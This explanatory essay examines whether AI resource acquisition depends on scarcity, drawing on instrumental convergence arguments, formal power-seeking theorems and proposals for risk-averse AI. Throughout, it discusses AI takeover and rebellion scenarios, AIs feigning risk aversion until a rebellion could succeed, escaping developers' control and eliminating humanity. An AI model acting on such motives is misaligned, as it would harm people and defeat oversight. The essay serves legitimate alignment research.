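# Does the case for instrumental resource acquisition depend on how scarce resources are?

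## The argument for acquiring resources, and where scarcity could enter it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as resources and survival, help with a wide range of final goals, and that many agents will therefore pursue them. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use the thesis to predict what a very capable machine would do even when nobody knows its goals in detail. One prediction is that it would gather resources, meaning anything whose possession lets an agent take actions it could not otherwise take, such as energy, matter, money or computing power.

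Much of the dispute over this prediction is about how many goals favour gathering resources, and how strongly. Circumstances also matter. It is not obvious that an agent has equally good reason to take a resource when it is scarce, when there is more of it than anyone present can use, and when it grows back after use.

### The argument as Omohundro and Bostrom gave it

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is the drive to acquire resources. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference presentation of the same argument, listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argued that for almost all goals, having more of them lets a system do better. His recurring example is a robot that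 cares only about winning chess games. It needs computers to run its algorithms, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, a fuller restatement, argued that the robot will therefore develop subgoals of getting more computing power and more money, and that its harmless-looking chess goal ends up motivating break-ins and bank robberies.

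Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis in general form. He called instrumental values convergent when "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The two accounts combine into the following argument for acquiring resources.

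1. Acting on the world takes resources.
2. An agent with more resources can take more actions, and can still take the ones it could take before.
3. For most final goals, some of the added actions serve the goal better than the old ones did.
4. So most sufficiently capable agents will acquire resources, unless something counteracts the tendency.

Bostrom drew a stronger conclusion about a superintelligence with no serious rivals: for an extremely wide range of goals, it would have reason to acquire resources without limit. His argument has two premises. The first is that mature technology could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. The second is that self-reproducing space probes would collect resources with little further effort from the agent once the first probe succeeded.

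How much follows from the four steps is disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a claim about what agents are likely to pursue leaves open how far they will pursue it. Most people pursue money some of the time, but very few set out to own everything. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger premise that many agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Scarcity could have different effects on whether a resource is useful, whether agents pursue it, and whether they pursue it without limit, since a resource can be useful in small amounts but worthless in large ones.

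Step 3 faces a separate objection. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of a language model's training, treats the thesis as conditional and notes a recent philosophical argument that agents with different goals may also differ in their intermediate strategies. For example, an agent that proves theorems has little use for farmland. The objection is weaker for money and energy, which agents can convert into other things, than for any particular good.

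### Agents, policies and rewards

Stating the argument exactly requires a few concepts from decision theory. Here, an agent is anything that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. A utility function represents the goal by assigning a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility of a choice. For example, if a courier robot's only goal is to deliver a parcel by noon, and success has utility 1 and failure 0, the expected utility of a route is the probability that the robot arrives in time.

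A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. "Take the canal path unless it is flooded, in which case take the main road" is a policy. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, usually describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. The agent collects rewards as it acts, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected total.

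Most MDPs shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

An agent's patience affects whether it gathers resources. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 per step from now on, or spend five steps collecting tools, earning nothing, and then earn 1.5 per step forever. Collecting the tools is worth γ⁵ × 1.5/(1 − γ), and starting work immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ). Collecting is therefore better only if γ⁵ exceeds two thirds, that is, if γ is above roughly 0.92. Given the same reward function and opportunities, an agent with γ = 0.95 collects the tools and an agent with γ = 0.9 does not.

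The rest of the argument relies mainly on marginal value, which is what one more unit of a resource adds to the achievement of the agent's goal, given what the agent already has. Marginal value can be zero even when the agent can't do without the resource. A diver needs air, for example, but one who has a full tank for a short dive gains nothing from a tenth spare tank. Omohundro used the concept to describe how a rational system divides resources among its own parts. If an extra unit would add more to expected utility in one part than in another, the system does better by moving a unit to that part, and it can keep improving the division until the marginal contributions are equal. The same reasoning applies to acquisition. An agent has reason to take another unit as long as the unit's marginal value exceeds what the agent gives up to get it.

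### The step that holds at any quantity

One part of the argument needs no assumption about how much of the resource exists. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state it for an agent with a fixed objective, a fixed model of its environment and a fixed history. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to the agent now, and Π₂ the set open to it after it gains a resource. Write B(Π) for the best expected value the agent can reach with the policies in a set Π (strictly, the least upper bound, since an infinite set may have no single best member). If the old policies all remain available, at no extra cost and with their values unchanged, then

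B(Π₂) ≥ B(Π₁) whenever Π₁ ⊆ Π₂.

The proof is that the agent can ignore the new options and still achieve whatever it could before, so its best achievable outcome cannot get worse. This is true whether resources are scarce or abundant.

The result is also weak, as the courier robot shows. Suppose the main road gives it a 0.6 chance of arriving by noon and the canal path gives 0.8. A coin would open a toll bridge with a 0.9 chance, raising the robot's best chance from 0.8 to 0.9. A second coin would open a fourth route, a toll tunnel with a 0.7 chance, but the robot's best chance would stay at 0.9. The result shows only that the best chance cannot fall, and the agent has a reason to go after a coin only if the coin would raise that chance.

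In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney examines when an agent becomes more likely to choose a situation because it offers more options. He imagines an agent whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and compares the sets of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can reach. If situation A offers every lottery that situation B offers and some more, the agent is more likely to choose A than B, but not certain to. Some possible goals favour the extra lotteries; for the rest, A and B are equally good and the agent picks between them at random. The choice of A becomes practically certain under a stricter condition, when A extends B's lotteries in every direction, so that whichever lottery the agent likes best in B, A offers one that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome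 to a better one. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come closest to meeting this condition, although Tarsney concedes that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with every end.

The other weakness is the phrase "at no extra cost". Sienicki and Sienicki stress that acquiring resources in practice can take time, change the environment or provoke responses, and that a fair comparison has to count these effects. If the robot needs half an hour to earn its first coin, its chances might drop to 0.4 on the main road, 0.5 on the canal path and 0.7 over the bridge. Although it now has more routes, its best chance is 0.7, down from the 0.8 it would have had by setting off at once. This is consistent with the inequality, which applies only if the old policies keep their value, and here the delay lowered it.

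The philosopher Gallow, whose objection Tarsney quotes, suspects that such results are true only because of how their proponents define power, since "cost-free" abilities by definition never hurt. Tarsney replies that the results also show what an agent would give up to gain an ability. Suppose the robot can get the coin only by running a risk p of being wrecked, which has utility 0. It gains by trying as long as (1 − p) × 0.9 exceeds 0.8, so it should accept any risk below one in nine. If the bridge had raised its chances only from 0.8 to 0.81, the limit would be about one in eighty. What an agent will risk or give up for a resource therefore depends on how much the resource adds. The inequality holds at any quantity, but it does not specify that amount. Tarsney also grants that real choices rarely have the form the results assume, since most actions open some possibilities and close others.

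### Scarce, abundant and regenerating

A resource is scarce when the agents present could use more of it than there is, and abundant when there is more than they can use. A regenerating resource grows back after use, at a rate that may depend on how much is left.

The everyday example of scarcity, eggs, comes from the economist Lionel Robbins, whose *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) defined scarcity as "limitation in relation to demand". Good eggs are scarce because there are not enough to go round. Bad eggs may be much rarer, but they are not scarce, because nobody wants them. The usual example of abundance is outdoor air, which *Some General Remarks on Private Property* (2026) describes as a good that people have no reason to appropriate, since doing so would take time and effort. Grass in a pasture regenerates, so sheep can graze it year after year, but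 if they crop it to the roots it grows back slowly or not at all.

Whether a resource is scarce or abundant depends on how its supply compares with its possible uses, not on the amount alone. Robbins imagined two communities with identical goods, one of ascetics and one of pleasure-lovers. Goods that are free for the ascetics may be scarce for the pleasure-lovers. The relation can also change while the stock stays the same. The armistice of 11 November 1918 removed the demand for Britain's enormous munitions-making capacity but left the factories intact. In *Principles of Economics* (1871), a founding text of marginal economics, Menger adds that the comparison must cover a period of time. People economise on a good when they require more of it over the period they are planning for than is available in that period, so firewood that is plentiful for a week may be scarce for a winter.

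So a resource can be cheap without being abundant. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition (2026)*, an economic model of automation, argues that a falling unit cost is not enough, because demand changes in response, and supply must exceed this new demand. For an agent whose goal can absorb any quantity, such as computing as many digits of pi as possible, computing power never becomes abundant. The claim that AI systems will be harmless in a world of plenty therefore depends on an unstated assumption about their goals.

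Whether a resource regenerates is a separate question from whether it is scarce or abundant. Grass can be scarce for a thousand sheep and abundant for two, and it grows back in both cases. Regeneration makes time relevant, since the amount an agent takes today affects how much there will be tomorrow.

### Where scarcity could make a difference

Scarcity could enter the argument most directly through how much the agent can use. Step 3 holds only if added resources improve the agent's prospects, and they stop doing so at satiation, the point beyond which more adds nothing to the goal. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence without rivals would not be content with a modest supply, because it could always put the surplus into defences or further calculation. If he is right, satiation comes very late or never, and few resources are abundant for such an agent.

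Scarcity tends to make an extra unit of a resource more valuable to an agent, but also harder to acquire. It could therefore make the agent either more or less likely to take another unit. Bostrom argued that expansion would stay worthwhile even under steeply declining returns because acquiring resources would take less and less effort. He allowed that agents without an easy way to acquire more resources may often find it not worth the investment.

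Much of the argument also depends on whether the agent can undo a loss. If it can collect a resource just as easily next year, it gives up little by waiting until the resource is useful. Omohundro argued that a system that acquires resources sooner can use them for longer and can keep others from using them. The first advantage disappears if the system has no use for the resources yet, and the second if the system is alone. But when a missed chance or a lost asset can't be recovered, an agent has reason to secure things it does not yet need, and formal theorems on power-seeking rely heavily on such cases.

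Finally, scarcity depends on who else wants the resource. A well that is abundant for one household may be scarce for ten, so the arrival of other agents can create scarcity with no change in supply. Their presence also makes resources easier or harder to take, depending on how strong they are. According to Omohundro, a system will have reason to get resources that others hold by trade, manipulation, theft or worse. Bostrom was more cautious about rivals of similar power. He wrote that a late starter may find everything already claimed, and that an agent that merely suspects it has powerful competitors faces strategic considerations that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

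## How much an agent can use

Some goals stop benefiting from more resources early, some late and some never. Suppose a data centre offers 1,000 spare hours of computing time to a single program. A program that calculates digits of pi can always use more time, so the hours are scarce for it. A program that runs a company's payroll needs only ten hours, so for it they are abundant. The case is less clear for a program that estimates an average from random samples. Every extra hour makes its estimate a little more precise, so by definition the hours are scarce for it too, but the thousandth hour adds almost nothing.

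### The stopping rule

Let w be the amount of a resource that an agent holds and u(w) the utility it gets from that amount. An agent with a linear goal gains the same utility from every unit. With a logarithmic goal, the standard example of diminishing returns, each unit adds less than the one before but always adds something. An agent with a completable goal gains no more utility beyond a certain amount, here set at ten units.

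The table shows where each agent stops if it takes another unit only while that unit's marginal value exceeds its marginal cost. Costs are in the same units as utility.

| Goal | u(w) | Marginal value | Stops at, if a unit costs 0.01 | Stops at, if a unit costs 0.001 | Stops at, if units are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w | 1 | never | never | never |
| Logarithmic | ln w | about 1/w | about 100 | about 1,000 | never |
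| Completable | w/10 up to ten units, then 1 | 0.1 up to ten units, then 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The linear agent takes everything it can get, unless a unit costs more than 1, in which case it takes nothing. The logarithmic agent takes ten times as much when the cost per unit falls to a tenth. Only the agent with the completable goal has a limit on how much it can use, so a large enough supply can satisfy it.

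The rule needs care when marginal value does not fall steadily. If a rocket needs ten tonnes of fuel to reach orbit, the first nine are useless without the tenth, so an agent that considered one tonne at a time would never start acquiring fuel. It has to compare the value of all ten tonnes with their total cost.

According to *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, an agent would use every joule of energy it could reach if for every plan there is another that uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. Since expected utility already counts what the agent gives up, this means that marginal value exceeds marginal cost at every quantity. A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible could obviously meet this condition. Arbital's less obvious example is a machine whose only goal is to keep a button pressed. One plan might succeed with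 probability 0.999, and a plan that uses up one more star might succeed with probability 0.9999.

### Why a finished task may still leave a use for resources

Bostrom made the same point about completable goals in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose a programmer tells an AI to make a million paperclips and then stop. Bostrom argued that a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability to it having failed to achieve its goal". It could have miscounted, so counting again or building better counting equipment has a higher expected utility than halting. Bostrom called the result infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns much of the reachable world into infrastructure for a goal that seemed modest. The size of the goal makes little difference. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's guide to the chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of an AI that has to make only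 ten paperclips.

A simple model shows how strong this motive is. Suppose success is worth 1, the AI is certain to fail with no resources, and each unit halves the chance of failure. After n units the chance of failure is 2⁻ⁿ, so unit n adds 2⁻ⁿ to expected utility. If acquiring each unit reduces utility by 0.001, the AI stops after nine units, with a 99.8% chance of success, because the ninth adds about 0.002 and the tenth would add slightly less than 0.001. If there is no such reduction, the AI never stops acquiring units.

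The AI uses few units even when the cost is tiny. At a cost of one millionth per unit it stops after 19 units, and at one billionth after 29. But this assumes that each unit halves the remaining doubt. If the chance of failure after n units were 1/(n + 1), the AI would stop after 31 units at a cost of 0.001 and after 999 at a cost of one millionth. More of the same resource might also stop helping altogether. If a single fault could corrupt every count, a thousand further counts would not change the probability of that fault.

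An AI that cares only about its ten paperclips loses nothing by spending money or wearing out machines, unless this makes the paperclips less likely. It has a reason to stop acquiring resources only if taking more is dangerous. Suppose each time it takes a unit, there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody notices and undoes its work. It would again stop after nine units.

Bostrom's argument therefore seems correct that an agent has a motive to acquire more resources, but it gives little indication of how strong that motive is. An agent with a completable goal still has some use for further resources, but a small drawback is enough to outweigh it. The drawbacks are likely to be smallest where resources are plentiful and unguarded. A large supply therefore leaves such an agent with a reason to acquire more and may remove its reason to stop.

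Designers could restore that reason by setting a deadline, since a recount is useful only if the AI can still correct a shortfall. If the task is to make ten paperclips by midnight, counting them after midnight achieves nothing, although a powerful system could do a great deal before then. Grace mentions that short time horizons make large investments in infrastructure less valuable. Another option is an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's utility when it changes the world. In effect, each further change then lowers utility by at least some minimum amount. According to Arbital, an agent with such a penalty can be expected to take only the minimum it needs if its goal can be satisfied with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time. The article adds that engineers would have to build such an agent deliberately, since most goals that one could write down lack these properties.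 That claim is about possible goals, not the goals that training is likely to produce.

### Resources for use and resources in reserve

Agents also hold resources in reserve against shocks, hoping never to use them. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) describe two people taking a bus to the airport, only one of whom has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That person is better placed to get there, even if the bus runs on time and they spend only the bus fare.

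Abundance removes an agent's reason to take more of a resource for present use, but it removes the reason to hold reserves only if the supply is sure to be there when the agent needs it. Suppose a pump uses ten litres of fuel a week, and the depot next door has 1,000. The pump's operator has no present use for an eleventh litre. But suppose there is a 5% chance the depot will close for one week and a 1% chance it will close for two, and that the whole project, worth 1, fails if the pump ever stops. A reserve of ten litres then adds 0.05 to expected utility, and a second ten litres adds 0.01. If storing each ten litres lowers expected utility by 0.02, the operator should store ten and no more. These figures would be the same if the depot held 100,000 litres, because the operator is insuring against losing access to the fuel.

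Shortage can also change how much risk an agent takes without changing its goal. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents* (2025) models agents that choose repeatedly among uncertain options and must stop permanently if their resources run out. This risk makes them more cautious in some conditions and more reckless in others, which can put them at odds with the people they act for. Suppose an agent needs ten units by tonight to keep going. If it has nine, it should prefer a sure two units to a coin toss for 20. If it has five, it should prefer a one in four chance of six units to a sure two, because two would leave it short, even though the gamble yields less on average.

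An agent that wants to prepare for shocks need not take control of resources, because a larger stock may not be the best protection. Levinstein and Rushing give the example of a mathematician who would cross the street for $10 million but might not spend much of her life getting rich, because that would take time from proving theorems. They also suggest that an AI calculating pi might do better to maintain a healthy economy that produces and improves computer chips than to seize the chip factories. These examples are speculative, and Levinstein and Rushing conclude only that whether an agent would take control of resources depends on its goal and abilities.

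### Settling for good enough

The stopping rule describes an agent that weighs every unit against what it takes to get it. Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, doubted that living things choose this way. *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) describes an organism that needs only food, which lies in scattered heaps. The organism rests when it has eaten enough, wanders when it is hungry, and heads for food when it sees some. Its chance of survival depends on how common the food is, how far it can see and how long it can last between meals. Simon called this satisficing, which means searching only until you find an option that is good enough.

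Satisficing seems to answer Bostrom's argument. If an AI needs only a 95% chance of having made its ten paperclips, it reaches that level with five units in the halving model and has no reason to take a sixth, even if it would give up nothing to get it.

This standard rules out bad plans but not extravagant ones. One plan that gives at least a 95% chance of ten paperclips is to build a second AI that makes that chance as high as possible. The first AI would be indifferent between this plan and any other that meets the standard. It could also turn itself into a maximizer, since nothing in its goal favours staying as it is. Whether it would do either depends on how it searches for plans. If it considers the smallest plans first, it will find a way to bend some wire long before it considers designing a successor. If it takes whatever plan comes up first, there is no such assurance. It would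 help to set an upper limit on resources as well as a minimum chance of success, provided that the limit covers whatever the AI builds.

Abundant resources make satisficing easier, but they also make wasteful plans easier to carry out. When resources are so scarce that only the best plan meets the required standard, a satisficer has to do what a maximizer would do. Simon suggested in a 1955 paper that people raise their standards when good options are easy to find. A satisficer built this way would need more to be satisfied as its supply grew.

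### Giving AI systems a limited appetite

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would pay AI systems to cooperate, and some aim to make the systems' preferences cheap to satisfy. In the most detailed, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. The training is meant as a second line of defence in case a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

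Diminishing returns affect how much an agent will risk. Suppose an agent with 100 units can take a gamble that would leave it with 10,000 units if it wins and one if it loses. An agent with a linear goal should accept if its chance of winning is above about 1%, and one with a logarithmic goal only if the chance is above 50%. But logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize could still tempt the second agent at very long odds. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend a function that levels off,

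u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the agent's wealth and α sets how quickly the value of further wealth falls. If α is 0.01 and w is in dollars, each extra $69 halves the distance to the maximum utility of 1. This is the same curve as in the paperclip example, with $69 in place of one unit.

Suppose such an AI thinks that a rebellion would have a 50% chance of winning it unlimited wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing, and that there is only a 51% chance that humans would pay what they promise for its cooperation. The expected utility of rebelling is 0.5, so cooperating is better if 0.51 × u(w) exceeds 0.5. This requires a payment of about $394, or roughly ten cents a day when spread over time. With α at one millionth, a much weaker aversion to risk, the payment would be about $3.94 million. An AI with linear utility would demand more than half the universe, even if it trusted the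 humans completely.

The calculation works only if the AI thinks that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may not hold for extremely powerful systems, and hope to use weaker systems to help align later ones. They also accept that their AI would still prefer more resources to fewer. Its utility approaches 1 but never reaches it, so it would always have a reason to take any resource that was free and safe to take. The proposal limits only how much risk the AI would take to get more.

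For that reason Elliot Callender, in the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, called the result a "maximizer in a trenchcoat" rather than a satisficer. Callender expected it to put all its effort into avoiding risk, which might itself require control over the world. Thornley and MacAskill had considered a version of this worry, in which a successful takeover could protect an AI's goals from unpredictable events, just as more counting could guard against error in its number of paperclips. They modelled the events as random changes of the same kind in every outcome except a successful takeover. However large they made those changes, the payment needed to keep the AI cooperating rose only from the equivalent of 392.95 paperclips to 393.18.

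In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that an AI living on wages depends on developers who may one day cut it off, so it has a reason to secure its own supply of resources. Thornley replied that an AI paid $10 a day would care mostly about its next $400, which it would very likely receive before being cut off, whereas an escape attempt would put that money at risk immediately. Dai also doubted that additional resources always become steadily less valuable as an AI gains more. If the AI faced a war that one side would win outright, more resources might be nearly worthless until it had almost enough to win, and then extremely valuable. Thornley agreed that this would follow if only winning could help the AI, but thought that condition unlikely. The exchange suggests that training an AI to value wealth in a certain way may not be enough, because the value of wealth also depends on what the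 AI can do with it.

### Can training produce such preferences?

Thornley and MacAskill suggest several training methods. Developers could offer an AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, reward it for choosing as the utility function recommends, and let it spend what it wins. They could also pay it during ordinary reinforcement learning, using a formula that makes its expected utility rise in step with its expected reward. One advantage is that developers can calculate the right choice in a gamble, whereas it is often hard to judge how well an AI has followed instructions. Another is that training does not have to produce one particular goal. Even a system that values paperclips would be acceptable, as long as it values them in a way that makes it averse to risking its resources.

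The main difficulty is that developers can train risk aversion only with small sums but need it to hold when the prize is enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor, Maltbie and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it written choices between cooperating for a modest payment and rebelling for an astronomical one. The model chose to cooperate in about 2% of cases before training and about 70% after training on examples of risk-averse answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers instead gave 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity directly gave 39%.

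A preference learned at low stakes can carry over to much higher stakes, but even the best method left the model choosing rebellion in nearly a third of cases. It is also unclear how much these choices reveal about a capable system with a real opportunity to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill concede that an AI that already had large ambitions and understood its training could pretend to be risk-averse until a rebellion had a good chance of success. They hope that risk aversion is simple enough for a system to learn before it can pretend in this way. One critic in the discussion thought it somewhat implausible that a badly misaligned system would generalize as they need it to, and called this probably the most important point of disagreement.

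Partial success might have its own drawbacks. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that a cautious AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it, giving no early warning. The reply was that people could pay the AI to reveal its misalignment, which would provide a similar warning without the damage. The critic who doubted the generalization thought that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than evidence from such a deal, and that a very cautious AI might refuse deals as well. Thornley answered that people could get the more convincing evidence only by letting an AI attempt a takeover that might succeed.

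## Why plenty elsewhere may not protect what is nearby

Earth is a tiny part of what exists, so even an agent that wants unlimited resources would find most of them elsewhere. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) concluded that AI systems would have no reason to fight humans, because people can live only in a thin layer of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs would be suited to space and could expand into the whole universe. He expected them to leave Earth for good, much as most of humanity left its birthplace in the East African Rift Valley.

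Tipler had other grounds for optimism, including a belief that AIs would share the peaceful habits of scientists, but his argument from abundance has gaps of its own. He thought that AIs might take other planets apart, which suggests that they would have a use for planets. People also still live in the Rift Valley although most of humanity lives elsewhere, and some AIs could likewise keep using Earth after most had left.

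### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which they could check arguments like Tipler's. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and the action it chooses determines which resources it gets back. Resources include matter, energy, machines and techniques. A modeller can represent space travel, for instance, by specifying that the agent has no effect on a distant region until it has acquired and spent certain resources.

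The agent judges the universe by its final state, and its utility is a sum over regions,

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ has the same value for every state the region could be in. Let h be the region where humans live. If the agent is indifferent to h, anything it does there is a means to some end in another region.

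The theorems concern two kinds of plan for a single region. A cheap lunch is a plan that always returns the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields new ones. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for the other regions if it uses only resources those plans leave idle.

### The three theorems

If the agent is indifferent to h, and a cheap lunch in h is compatible with one of its optimal strategies, then by Theorem 1 at least one optimal strategy takes resources from h. This is because adding the cheap lunch to the original optimal strategy doesn't change how the other regions end up. The agent does not care how h ends up, so its utility is unchanged and the new strategy is optimal too.

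This result is weak, because Theorem 1 shows only that the agent is not guaranteed to leave h alone. Taking from h would not make the agent worse off, but it might not make it better off either, and the original strategy, which may have left h alone, is still optimal.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the agent must take from h. Let u be the highest utility it can reach in the other regions with no resources from h. Suppose that a strategy b for those regions would do better, and that a compatible cheap lunch in h supplies the resources b needs. Then, if the agent is indifferent to h,

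U(b) > u implies that every optimal strategy takes resources from h.

A strategy that takes nothing from h can reach at most u, but the agent has another strategy, b, that does better. The condition U(b) > u expresses scarcity, because it means that the agent cannot reach the better result using only what it can find elsewhere.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about h. Let Δ be the difference in the agent's utility between the best and worst states h could be in. If U(b) > u + Δ, every optimal strategy again takes resources from h, so the agent's concern for h can protect it only if the gain from taking those resources is small enough. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, called this a "defection threshold".

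### Four bits in the human region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or vice versa. Its goal is to end with as many ones as possible, and it may give ones in some regions more weight than ones in others.

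Suppose the human region has four bits and the agent gives it no weight. In every other region, each one is worth 1. The agent can get energy by burning bits in the human region, which takes no energy. It can also burn a zero elsewhere and use the energy to flip another zero to a one. The table shows the most new ones the agent can create for a given number of human bits burned and zeros elsewhere.

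| Human bits burned | New ones, with ten zeros elsewhere | New ones, with nine zeros elsewhere | New ones, with two zeros elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

With ten zeros elsewhere, the agent burns all four human bits to flip four zeros, then burns three of the remaining six to flip the other three. In total, it turns seven zeros into ones. With nine zeros, it needs to burn only three human bits, because burning the fourth would leave one zero over and no energy to flip it. This is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent burns "all or all but one" of the human bits. They prove this for any case with at least as many zeros elsewhere as bits in the human region.

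That condition fails when there are only two zeros elsewhere. The agent burns two human bits to flip both zeros, and then has nothing left to do. Burning the other two human bits and leaving them alone are both optimal, because energy is now abundant for this agent and it has no reason to take more. A small penalty for burning would be enough to make it leave them alone, but it might burn them if it had even a small doubt about whether it had finished, of the kind Bostrom described.

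A larger universe would not save the human region. Suppose there are a million zeros elsewhere. The agent can create 500,000 ones without the human bits and 500,002 with them, so it still burns all four human bits. Every zero elsewhere is a source of energy, but it is also something to spend energy on, so adding more zeros never makes energy abundant.

Now suppose instead that the agent values only one distant region, which contains ten zeros, and that a hundred bits lie in an asteroid belt it is indifferent to. The belt supplies all the energy the agent can use, so the agent doesn't need the human region. Tipler's conclusion could hold in such a universe, where most of what lies elsewhere is useful to the agent only as fuel. It fails for an agent that wants to improve every place it can reach. The two cases differ in how much of the universe the agent's goal covers, not in how large the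 universe is.

The Bit Universe also shows how Theorem 3 works. Suppose the four human bits are all ones, and the agent values each at w, where a one elsewhere is worth 1. If there are ten zeros elsewhere, burning all four human bits gains the agent two ones and loses it 4w, so it burns them if w is below 0.5 and leaves them alone if w is above 0.5. For example, an agent that values a one in the human region at 40% of a one elsewhere would still burn all four.

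### Distance, delay and conflict

In their reply to Tipler, Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent can use resources from both Earth and elsewhere, so what matters is whether stripping Earth's biosphere, on top of everything else the agent is doing, would yield more than it uses, not how Earth compares with other sources. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter, or ten days' worth of sunlight. Humans already get more out of these resources than they put in, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that a superintelligence could not. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) likewise asks whether the biosphere contains more energy than it takes to extract.

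The reply depends on which obstacles to getting resources are counted, and distance mostly supports it. Jessica Taylor (2025) points out in *On Eating the Sun* that the Sun is eight light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The next star is 4.25 light-years away, more than 250,000 times as far. The abundance Tipler had in mind is real, but nearly all of it is far away, and an AI that started on Earth would have to use nearby resources to reach it.

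Within the solar system, distant resources can be more attractive than those on Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares allow that it may be easier to cool computers in space and to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt. Suppose an AI has ten mining robots, each able to bring in five units a year from the asteroids or three from Earth. It sends all ten to the asteroids. Mining Earth is then not compatible with its other plans, in the theorems' sense, because no robots are idle. But if the robots can build more robots, the best asteroid sites eventually fill up and mining Earth becomes worthwhile. Better opportunities elsewhere may therefore only delay the mining of Earth, unless they grow as fast as the AI's capacity to use them.

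The model leaves out delay. The agent can take as many steps as it likes, and only the final state counts. The definition of a cheap lunch also requires every step to return what the agent put in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example, since panels return the energy it takes to make them, but they fit the definition only if one step is long enough to both build the panels and recover that energy. The theorems don't cover an investment that ties up resources for years while the agent has urgent uses for them.

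An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable might also have to expand more slowly. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach only gradually, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain.

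That is a small loss only for an extremely patient agent. If γ is the agent's discount factor per month, a month's delay loses it a share 1 − γ of everything it hopes to gain. With γ at 0.99, the share is 1%, ten million times Greenblatt's figure. To an agent this impatient, a resource that arrives in a century is worth about six millionths of one that arrives today, so it cares little about plentiful resources in distant galaxies and much more about those close by. Greenblatt adds that impatience would make an AI less eager to take over and more willing to accept a deal with humans.

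If people fight back and destroy some of the machines that come to strip a region, the plan no longer returns everything the agent put in, so it is not a cheap lunch. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity might well decide that Earth is not worth a war. But such an AI would also have a motive to attack that has little to do with Earth's energy. Soares argues that humanity, having built one superintelligence, could build another that might be a real rival, and that disposing of people would be easier than guarding against this forever.

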